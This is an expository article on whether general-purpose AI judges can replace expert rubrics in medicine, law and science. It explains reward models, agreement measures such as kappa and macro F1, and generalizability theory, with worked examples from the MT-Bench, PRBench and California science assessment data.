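# Can general-purpose AI judges stand in for domain rubrics in medicine, law and science?

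## AI judges, reward models and rubrics, and how agreement is measured

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers turned to AI judges because many useful questions have no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice exam or a sum, but not advice on chest pain or a defence strategy in a criminal case, and paying physicians or lawyers to read thousands of such answers is expensive. Experts can also write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, for someone else to grade with. Much of the argument over AI evaluation in medicine, law and science is about whether a general-purpose model still needs the experts' rubric and whether it grades as they would.

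### General judges

A general judge is a general-purpose language model with no special training for the field. An evaluator gives it instructions, the user's question and the answer, and it returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published their judging prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. For a single answer, they instructed the model to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", explain itself briefly and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. Scoring one answer alone is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

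The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, so 6 systems make 15 pairs and 20 systems make 190. Pointwise scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. Pairwise judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. They addressed this by running both orders and counting a win only when the same answer won both times.

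### Reward models

A reward model gives answers a score, or a preference between them, that can steer the training of another model. The usual kind puts out a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe. The training data are prompts with two answers each, one "chosen" and one "rejected" by human annotators or by some automatic check. The model learns a score $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that the first answer is the preferred one:

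$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

An answer has a 50% predicted probability of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1 point and 88% if it leads by 2. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising the average of $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

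The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning by itself and doesn't show that an answer is safe to send to a patient. This kind of reward model takes its standard from whatever the annotators' choices had in common, including their mistakes, and has no written criteria.

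Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores answers from the model being trained, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the top score. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for AI judges, contrasts reward models with pairwise judges, which compare two answers directly. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. The distinction between a reward model and a general judge is not strict, though. Malik and colleagues tested general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside purpose-built reward models by prompting the general models to rate answers or pick the best of four.

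### Domain rubrics and generic rubrics

A domain rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that experts in a field write for one task or type of task. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Weights run from −10 to +10, and a negative weight marks something a good answer should not contain.

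In one of the legal tasks, a New Hampshire police officer searched a house without a warrant and the resident filmed the officer on a smartphone. The resident was charged with felony wiretapping because the video had sound. The resident's lawyer wants the best defence strategy before trial. Here are six of the criteria, shortened, with an invented answer graded against them.

| Criterion | Weight | Invented answer |
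|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the prevailing law in the First Circuit | +10 | met |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment does not plead a knowing mental state | +9 | not met |
| Infers that a driveway is often publicly visible | +7 | met |
| Notes that New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from Massachusetts's | +5 | not met |
| Suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 | met |
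| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | −5 | met |

The −5 is an illustration: the rubric's authors classed a mention of *Gerring* as "detrimental", a band that runs from −7 to −4. To score the answer, a grader adds up the weights of the criteria it meets and divides by the total of the positive weights:

$$\frac{10 + 7 + 3 - 5}{10 + 9 + 7 + 5 + 3} = \frac{15}{34} \approx 0.44$$

Without the stray citation, the same answer would score 20/34, or 0.59. A system's overall score is the average over all tasks, with a floor of zero.

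A generic rubric is a fixed list of broad qualities that evaluators apply to every task. The six qualities in the prompt by Zheng and colleagues are one example. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used another for chatbot conversations: factual accuracy, satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, specificity and response length. They gave each criterion its own verdict. Educational testers call this an "analytic" rubric, as opposed to a "holistic" one, which yields a single overall score. A generic rubric can therefore be as itemised as a domain rubric, but it doesn't specify the relevant law. Once a lawyer has added *Glik* to a domain rubric, a grader who has never heard of the case can check whether an answer cites it. To rate the same answer for "accuracy", the grader must already know the First Circuit's position and notice unprompted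 that *Gerring* doesn't belong.

Experts' lists of criteria also have faults. An answer gets no credit for a sound defence that the list's author didn't think of. When Akyürek and colleagues had other experts review the criteria, the reviewers rejected about 6% of them.

### Who writes, who applies, and what form the verdict takes

Anyone who sets up an evaluation of this kind has to choose who writes the criteria, who applies them to answers, and whether the verdict is a score for one answer or a choice between two. Discussions often conflate these three choices.

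Who writes the criteria, who applies them and whether the result is a score or a comparison are largely independent choices. In *PRBench*, professionals write the criteria and a general model applies them one at a time to produce a score. Most large professional benchmarks now work this way, including HealthBench in medicine. Zheng and colleagues wrote a single line of criteria and had GPT-4 use it both to score individual answers and to choose between pairs. The format is the easiest of the three choices to change afterwards, because an evaluator can score two answers separately and see which did better. When Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-4's scores, the results matched its direct pairwise choices in 97% of first-turn cases where neither method gave a tie.

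Models can write criteria too. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) say in *Rubricon* that rubrics are expensive to produce by hand. Their software has a model draft several rubrics for a task, keeps the draft that best separates a set of sample answers, then adds criteria for what it overlooked and removes any that look shallow or misdirected.

A general model can "stand in" for a domain rubric, or for the expert behind it, in three senses. It can judge without a domain rubric, relying on what it learned in training. It can apply a rubric that experts wrote, which saves them marking time but keeps their criteria. Or it can write the rubric itself. Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. If a model and a lawyer using the same checklist agree on whether an answer cites *Glik*, the model can evidently apply the checklist, but their agreement doesn't show whether it would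 have looked for *Glik* without one.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can mislead because graders can often agree by chance. If two graders each mark a random 90% of criteria as met, without looking at the answers, both will say "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the criteria and "not met" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time.

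Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader uses each verdict,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two random graders have a kappa of (0.82 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0. To reach 0.5, they would have to agree on 91% of the criteria. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example with a higher kappa. Two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. They call the same 6 abnormal and the same 11 normal, and they differ on 3. Their 85% agreement is only slightly above the random graders' 82%, but their verdicts are more evenly split between the two categories, so chance would produce only 52% agreement and kappa is 0.69.

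Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A verdict's F1 is the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the average number of times each of them did. The obstetricians score 6/7.5 = 0.80 on "abnormal" and 11/12.5 = 0.88 on "normal", so their macro F1 is 0.84. The random graders score 0.90 on "met" and 0.10 on "not met", so theirs is 0.50. Because rare and common verdicts count equally, graders can't score well by agreeing only on the common one. But guessing scores 0.50 here, so a macro F1 of 0.6 is much less impressive than a kappa of 0.6.

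When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can fall close to 0 even at 85% agreement, as Vanbelle and colleagues note, because there is little real variation for the graders to agree about. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a milder case in which one study found 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises the more basic objection that kappa measures whether two graders are consistent with each other, while someone choosing a judge wants to know whether it is correct. This objection is fair where the truth is known, but for open-ended medical or legal answers the nearest thing to truth is usually another expert's opinion, so agreement is nearly all that can be measured.

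Scores on a scale need different tools, such as the intraclass correlation. This is a family of measures of how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or leftover noise. (Statisticians call these parts of the variation variance components.) Say one grader gives five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a stricter grader gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Both put the answers in the same order with the same gaps, so the version that measures only consistency is a perfect 1. The version for absolute agreement counts the two-point difference in severity as error and comes to 0.56. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes a point about a quite different kind of rating that also applies here. Consistency is enough for picking the top of a ranking, but a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement. A hospital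 that wants only answers above some safety threshold therefore needs absolute agreement.

Rank correlation compares how two graders order the answers and ignores the scores themselves. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the graders order alike minus the share they order differently, so if there are no ties and they agree on 80% of pairs, tau is 0.6. *GenRubric* (2026), a study of model-written rubrics in healthcare, law and finance, reports both measures because a generated rubric and an expert one can have different score ranges, which would make their raw totals not comparable. Rank correlation does not measure differences in severity, so the strict and lenient graders above get a perfect 1.

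### How AI judges became standard

The study that did most to establish AI judges had little to do with specialist fields. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on topics such as writing, roleplay, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and collected answers from six models. They then compared GPT-4's pairwise choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This study is the source of the common claim that AI judges agree with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other.

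With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. The average also combines easy and hard comparisons, with agreement ranging from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% where one was plainly better. In an early test on ten mathematics questions, each run in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve some of the problems when asked directly. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and put its solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

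Even so, AI judging spread quickly. In June 2023 LMSYS, the group behind the study, added GPT-4-graded scores to its public ranking of chatbots, next to a rating based on 42,000 human votes (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). In 2026 Rao and Callison-Burch called AI judging the default approach for evaluating generated text at scale.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 newer judges. Raw agreement with the human votes was 79% to 85%, about the same as before, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties are a more likely explanation, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that the human voters called a tie, while kappa appears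 to include them. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's agreement in 2023 with ties counted. By the same arithmetic, the human voters of 2023 had a kappa of about 0.45 with one another, so on general chat the newer judges agree with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

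## Generalizability theory and what a reliability figure can show

Agreement measures such as kappa compare graders on one particular set of answers. They don't show whether an AI system would have done as well on other questions, or whether its score would have stayed the same with a different judge model or a reworded judging prompt. Educational testers met the same problem with essays and practical exams, where a mark depends on the task and the examiner as well as the examinee. Classical test theory splits each observed score into a true score and a single error term. In 1972 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published generalizability theory, which divides the error by source so that testers can find the largest source and work out how to reduce it. Robert Brennan, a measurement researcher at the University of Iowa, later wrote the theory's main modern textbook.

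### Objects of measurement, facets and designs

The object of measurement is whatever the tester wants to distinguish using the scores, such as the students in a school exam. In AI evaluation, it can be single answers or the systems that wrote them. A judge that makes many random mistakes on single answers may still rank systems well, because the mistakes average out over hundreds of tasks.

A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the task or the rater. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of an investigator who measures writing ability with essay prompts and raters. She decides which prompts and raters are acceptable. She might want college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another investigator might want high school teachers. Developers of a legal benchmark face the same choice, and may accept any practising lawyer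 as a grader or only criminal defence lawyers who know New Hampshire law. A person's universe score, which takes the place of the true score, is the average the person would get over all acceptable prompts and raters.

In a crossed design, every rater marks every person's work on every task. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a slide set from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives a medical example, a clinical exam in which the same two experts rated every student at each of five stations. In a nested design, some conditions occur only within others, as when each task has its own raters. Nesting is often cheaper, but if each task has a single rater who marks nothing else, nobody can tell whether low marks reflect a hard task or a severe rater.

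A facet, such as tasks or raters, is random if the tester treats the ones in the study as a sample and wants conclusions that also hold for the rest. It is fixed if the tester would use the same ones every time and draws no conclusions about others.

### The science assessment and its seven variance components

When persons, tasks and raters are fully crossed, the model for one score is

$$X_{ptr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_r + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{pr} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{ptr}$$

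Here $\mu$ is the overall average and each $\nu$ is a deviation from it due to a person, a task, a rater or some combination of them. Each deviation has a variance, and the seven variances add up to the total variance of single scores. A study that estimates these variances is called a G-study.

Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, analyzes data from a science assessment that California ran in 1989–90. Students spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one they worked out which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every student's written work on every task, from 0 to 4, using a rubric that teams of teachers had developed.

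| Component | Estimate | Share of total | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.298 | 29% | Some students do better across all tasks |
| Task | 0.092 | 9% | Some tasks are harder |
| Rater | 0.003 | under 1% | Some raters are more severe |
| Person × task | 0.493 | 48% | Students rank differently on different tasks |
| Person × rater | 0.000 | 0% | Raters rank students differently |
| Task × rater | 0.002 | under 1% | Raters differ on which tasks are hard |
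| Residual | 0.148 | 14% | The three-way interaction and everything else |

Nearly half of the variation came from the interaction of persons and tasks. One student might identify rocks well but do badly on the lake water task, while another does the reverse. The raters were almost interchangeable.

Nobody would grade a student on one task marked by one rater, so the next step is a D-study, which predicts how well average scores would work for any number of tasks $n_t$ and raters $n_r$. Averaging shrinks each component in proportion to the number of conditions it runs over. If only the ranking of students matters, the error variance is

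$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t n_r}$$

This is the relative error. Hard tasks and severe raters don't enter into it, because in a crossed design they affect every student alike. They do affect the level of the scores, so the absolute error includes them:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tr}}{n_t n_r}$$

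Each kind of error has its own coefficient, running from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings and the dependability coefficient is for levels:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

With California's five tasks and three raters, the relative error is 0.493/5 + 0.148/15 = 0.108, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.298/(0.298 + 0.108) = 0.73. With ten tasks and one rater, the error is 0.493/10 + 0.148/10 = 0.064, and the coefficient is 0.82. The second design is more reliable, although it uses 10 ratings per student instead of 15.

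Extra raters don't reduce the largest source of error, the person-by-task component, which the formula divides only by the number of tasks. With five tasks, that component adds 0.099 to the error however many raters mark each one, so the coefficient can't rise above 0.75. Fifteen tasks with one rater each would use the same 15 ratings as the original design and reach 0.87.

Adding tasks also makes the exam longer. Ten stations would take each student two and a half hours instead of an hour and a quarter. Fatigue doesn't limit AI systems, so for them the expensive part is finding experts to write more tasks and rubrics.

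The dependability coefficients are slightly lower, at 0.70 and 0.80. Brennan also uses the absolute error to calculate pass marks. If the standard is a score of 2 and students do eight tasks with one rater, a student needs an average of 2.6 for the examiner to be 95% confident that the student meets the standard. A minimum score for AI answers would need a similar margin.

### Why high agreement between raters can mislead

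Suppose the examiners had used only one task and checked their work in the usual way, by correlating two raters' scores. Every student would have done the same task, so the person-by-task component would look like a real difference between students. The expected correlation is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pt}}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pt} + \sigma^2_{pr} + \sigma^2_{ptr}} = \frac{0.298 + 0.493}{0.939} = 0.84$$

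But the generalizability coefficient for one task and one rater is 0.298/0.939 = 0.32. Both figures are correct. The raters agree about how well a student did on the lake water task, but their agreement is little evidence of how the student would do on other tasks. Brennan concludes that correlations between raters on a standard task almost always overestimate how far the scores generalize.

The rubric is another hidden condition. Brennan thinks the rater components were so small because the raters were well trained and had well-defined rubrics, and he notes that older studies without such training and rubrics found wide disagreement among raters. The small components are therefore not evidence of how raters would score without a rubric, or of whether a different team of teachers would have written a rubric that ranked the students the same way. Most studies of this kind use only one rubric,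 so it is a fixed facet even if no one intended it to be.

### Fixed facets and the "problem of one"

Brennan's writing example, which uses invented variance components, shows how much the choice between fixed and random matters. With three prompts and two raters, both treated as random, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74. If the investigator treats the prompts as fixed, the coefficient rises to 0.88 for the same scores. The person-by-prompt interaction then counts as signal instead of error, because the scores only have to measure how people write on these three prompts.

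Giving each prompt its own pair of raters also raises the coefficient slightly, from the crossed design's 0.74 to 0.76, because individual tastes then average out over six raters instead of two.

Brennan then doubles the number of prompts. The classical formula for lengthening a test, which treats all error alike, predicts that the coefficient will rise from 0.74 to 0.85, but it rises only to 0.82. The person-by-rater error does not shrink, because the same two raters mark the extra prompts.

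The extreme case is a study with only one rater or one task, which Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls "the problem of one". That single rater or task is effectively fixed, even when the investigator wants to generalize to others, so the analysis understates the error and overstates the coefficient. The correlation of 0.84 on a single science task has this problem. Larger samples don't fix it, and neither does repeating the study with a different single task each time, since every repetition has the same flaw.

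Brennan applies generalizability theory to automated scoring engines, the programs that testing companies use to grade essays. An engine works like one rater who grades everybody, so a study needs at least two engines to estimate how much the results depend on which engine is used. An engine's owner may not care about this dependence, but people who rely on the scores might.

He also objects to the usual way of validating an engine, comparing its scores with those of human raters. Such studies treat the engine as fixed and the humans as a random sample, so they allow for error in the humans' scores but assume there is none in the engine's. A study that compares one AI judge, under one prompt, with a panel of physicians has the same structure.

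### The single-judge ceiling

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, applies the seven-component model to AI evaluation, with AI models in place of students and human or AI judges in place of raters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds repeated runs, because the same judge can score the same answer differently the second time. It also treats the AI system as the object of measurement, whereas earlier applications to language models treated the item as the object. Measuring items suits questions about the quality of individual labels, but leaderboard readers want to know about systems.

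With $s$ for systems, $t$ for tasks, $j$ for judges and $e$ for variation between runs, the relative error is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{st}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{stj}}{n_t n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_j n_r}$$

where $n_r$ is now the number of runs. Most benchmarks use one judge, so $n_j = 1$. As the number of tasks grows, every term with $n_t$ underneath it shrinks towards zero. Only $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is left, and the generalizability coefficient approaches

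$$E\rho^2 \to \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

The system-by-judge component $\sigma^2_{sj}$ measures how far judges differ in the systems they favour. It creates the single-judge ceiling, a limit on reliability that adding tasks cannot raise. Suppose one judge favours answers with headings, and one system always writes headings. That system gains on every task, and adding tasks only measures the judge's preference more precisely. With $n_j$ judges, the limit becomes $\sigma^2_s / (\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}/n_j)$, so the only way to raise it is to add judges or find ones that differ less. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls running more items the field's habitual response to noisy evaluations, and "futile" against this component.

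These invented variances illustrate the size of the effect: 0.30 for the system, 0.10 for the system-by-judge component, 0.50 for the system-by-task component, and 0.60 for the three-way interaction and run-to-run variation combined.

| Design, one run each | Gradings per system | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 100 tasks | 100 | 0.730 |
| 1 judge, 1,000 tasks | 1,000 | 0.748 |
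| 1 judge, unlimited tasks | unlimited | 0.750 |
| 3 judges, 100 tasks | 300 | 0.882 |
| 3 judges, unlimited tasks | unlimited | 0.900 |

Going from 100 tasks to 1,000 raises reliability by less than 0.02. Adding two judges instead raises it by 0.15 and requires less than a third as many gradings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives a formula for the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can detect with 95% confidence, approximately $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$. In this example, one judge with unlimited tasks can detect only gaps of 0.88 points or more, while the standard deviation between systems is 0.55.

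An evaluator who uses only one judge can't separate the system variance from the system-by-judge component, so the analysis counts both as signal. With 100 tasks, it would give a reliability of (0.30 + 0.10)/(0.40 + 0.011) = 0.97, compared with 0.73 when generalizing to other judges. The 0.97 figure is correct for the claim that this judge prefers these systems in this order. Some benchmarks always use the same named judge, and their rankings can be very reproducible. But a clinic choosing between systems presumably cares about the quality of the medical advice rather than one judge's preferences.

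The ceiling is even lower for absolute scores, because a single judge's overall severity doesn't average out either. The dependability coefficient approaches $\sigma^2_s / (\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_{sj})$.

This does not prove that real AI judges have a low ceiling. The California raters had a person-by-rater component of zero, and if AI judges were like them, one judge would be enough. Only studies in which several judges all grade the same set of systems can measure this component. A good domain rubric might shrink it by leaving less room for judges' individual preferences. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends concrete rubrics, but to reduce differences in judges' severity, a separate component that has no effect on rankings when every judge grades every system.

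### Repeat runs and shared preferences

A common check on an AI judge is to run it again and see whether it gives the same scores. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows that this check can establish little. Kishore chose the variance components and simulated scores from them, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about actual models.

In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time, and three language models rate how appropriate each request is on a scale from 0 to 5. The object of measurement is now the individual request. Each model rates every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which makes 7,200 ratings.

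For a single configuration, meaning one model with one wording, the five runs agree closely. The median agreement is 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that can handle scales and any number of raters. But the generalizability coefficient for one run of one configuration is 0.74. The answers have a variance of 1.089, and the components that change their ranking are 0.052 for answer by wording, 0.154 for answer by model, 0.072 for the three-way interaction and 0.108 for variation between runs. These five numbers add up to 1.475, and both figures follow from them:

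$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.475} = 0.93 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.089}{1.475} = 0.74$$

Rerunning the same prompt on the same model repeats both the model's particular reaction to an answer and the effect of the prompt's wording. The first calculation counts these effects as signal, which is right only if nobody would ever use another model or wording, while the second counts them as error.

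More runs therefore help little. Five runs of one configuration raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, and unlimited runs would raise it to 0.80. Three models with one wording and one run each give 0.87. Four ratings per answer give 0.84 if they come from one model with four wordings, and 0.88 if from two models with two wordings each. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, makes runs agree more but does not change the differences between models or between wordings.

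Treating the three models as fixed raises the coefficient for all four wordings and all three models, with one run each, from 0.93 to 0.98. As Kishore says, the higher coefficient supports only the narrower claim about what this panel of models would judge. A real study's estimates would also be imprecise, because three models are a very small sample. Even with 7,200 ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the variance in severity between models runs from 0.02 to 4.14.

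Kishore also built a bias into the simulation by making all the models reward longer answers more than the human raters do. The average of the 12 configurations nonetheless passes every standard comparison with the humans. It correlates at 0.88 with the mean of three human raters, its average score is almost identical to theirs, and it agrees with individual raters better than they agree with one another.

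The bias only shows up when Kishore compares the gap between the models' and humans' scores for each answer with the answer's length. For every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation), the models' scores rise by 0.23 points relative to the humans'. Since all the models share this bias, it doesn't appear as disagreement between them. It adds to the apparent differences between answers, which the formula counts as signal, so the generalizability coefficient goes up. Extra judges average out only the biases that differ between them, which limits how much they can help with the single-judge ceiling.

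Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about real judges, which can share a bias towards longer answers or towards the answer they see first. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the order bias without human help. Exposing the length bias requires someone who can judge what the extra words are worth. In a medical answer, that takes an expert, because the extra words might be padding or a warning the patient needs.

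### An error-free grader with a reliability of 0.52

KR-20, another common statistic, needs neither expert labels nor a second judge. It measures internal consistency, meaning how far the items on a test rank the test-takers alike. As NCME points out, it equals the generalizability coefficient for a design whose only facet is the item. Evaluators can compute it from one judge's ticks on a checklist, with the criteria as the items. The result is easily mistaken for the judge's reliability, but it doesn't measure that, because the judge is not a facet in the design.

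Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this reading on answers with known flaws. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Each answer states a random selection of the elements for its question in fixed wording, and a misleading sentence often replaces a missing element. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every element without asking an expert. One answer about refrigerators includes five of the ten elements and wrongly says that evaporation releases heat into the interior. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave no credit for that sentence, but it did give credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentions.

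The judge returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for a fully correct set, so a perfect grader would have scored 0.52 on this measure of reliability.

The figure is low because of how Zhu constructed the answers. An answer that includes one element is only slightly more likely to include another (the average correlation is about 0.1), so an answer's score on ten elements is a poor guide to its score on ten others. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. KR-20 was about the same for a judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set of answers (0.457) as for one with a 10% error rate on a less varied set (0.451).

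The judge's verdicts gave almost the same KR-20 as the correct verdicts, but this was partly luck. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. The judge's errors were concentrated in particular questions and answers, and this kind of clustering raises the coefficient.

Generalizability coefficients depend on the spread of the objects in the same way, because that spread is in the numerator. If the variance among the California students had been half as large, the coefficient for ten tasks and one rater would have been 0.70 instead of 0.82, with the same raters and rubric. A benchmark that compares only the best few AI systems will tend to produce a lower coefficient than one that includes some weak ones, even though the judge is no worse. Zhu criticises a published study for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve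 as a judge, since the choice of answers can put the same judge above or below 0.7.

Two more elaborate statistics, both for pass-or-fail decisions, had the same problem of making the judge look better than a grader that never errs. With a pass mark of five elements, the judge made the right decision on 92.8% of the answers. A version of the dependability coefficient designed for pass marks was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the correct verdicts. Livingston-Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a pass or fail would match the decision from a much longer checklist, was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the correct verdicts.

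Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it was lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In medicine, accepting a missing element could mean giving credit for a safety warning that isn't there. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, and a team that knew this could rewrite those lines.

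The error rate probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The elements appear in the answers word for word, so the task is closer to spotting sentences than to assessing science. Zhu also left out the 30 answers with unusable verdicts, and counting them all as errors would raise the rate to 18.3%. But the argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on the exact rate.

### Which questions need expert labels, and which need more judges or prompts

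Under generalizability theory, an evaluator needs data in which a condition varies to estimate how much that condition matters. Assessing correctness also requires a standard from outside the judges. Zhu reaches a similar conclusion for AI judges, and the table below extends it to the other facets.

| Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| How often is the judge right, and is it too lenient or too strict? | Expert labels on a sample of the same answers |
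| Does it reward length or style more than it should? | Expert scores, and a measure of the feature |
| Would another judge model rank the systems the same way? | At least two judge models, preferably many more, on the same answers |
| Would a reworded instruction change the scores? | Several wordings that keep the same criteria |
| Would the ranking hold on other tasks? | A varied sample of tasks |
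| Would another expert's rubric give the same ranking? | At least two independently written rubrics |

Testing whether a general judge can apply a domain rubric mainly requires an expert label for each criterion. To test whether the judge can do without the rubric, researchers need the same answers graded with and without it, and an expert standard for deciding which set of grades is better. When a model writes the rubric, the rubric becomes a facet. If a model's rubric ranks systems differently from an expert's, the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much rankings differ between two experts' rubrics.

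Two or three judges or wordings are enough to reveal a problem but not to measure it well. Zhu simulated studies in which three wordings of an instruction were the only source of error. The dependability coefficient averaged 0.87, but single studies ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99, even with the most extreme tenth excluded. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write, and recommends that two experts confirm that they all mean the same thing, since a wording that added a criterion would be a different instrument.

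Expert labels contain error too. In Kishore's simulation, the coefficient for a single human rater is 0.69, lower than the 0.74 for a single AI configuration, and averaging three human raters raises it to 0.87. Checking an AI judge against one physician therefore repeats the problem of relying on a single rater, this time in the standard of comparison.

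## How reliably human experts grade, with rubrics and without

Evaluators usually rate an AI judge by how well it agrees with human experts, so its score depends partly on how well the experts agree with one another. Most of the evidence on agreement among experts comes from grading students and trainee physicians and from reviewing scientific papers.

### Rubrics and agreement between raters

Teachers who mark without a rubric can disagree widely. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) describes an investigation in which 100 teachers marked the same essay out of 100 and gave it scores from 60 to the upper 90s.

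Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They concluded that a rubric can make marking more consistent, especially if it has separate criteria, is specific to the topic, and comes with sample answers or training for the raters, but that it does not by itself make the marks valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. Reddy and Andrade reached similar conclusions in *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010), which covered 20 studies, only some of which dealt with reliability. If a rubric awards points for the number of sources, for example, raters will agree because sources are easy to count, but their marks won't show whether the sources support the argument.

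Controlled comparisons of grading with and without a rubric are rare, and the result of Rezaei and Lovorn's was unfavorable to the rubric. They wrote two essays on economic globalization. One was polished but did not properly answer the question and cited nothing. The other answered every part of the question but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 students, many of them working teachers, each marked one essay, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave writing mechanics only 10 of the 100 points.

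Marks varied more with the rubric than without it. Among education students who marked the polished essay, the standard deviation rose from 10.5 points to 15.1, and it rose in the other three groups too. Education students using the rubric gave the polished essay an average of 68 and the correct one 58.5, while business students scored the two about equally. On the criterion for citing sources, raters gave the polished essay an average of more than 8 points out of 15, although it had no citations.

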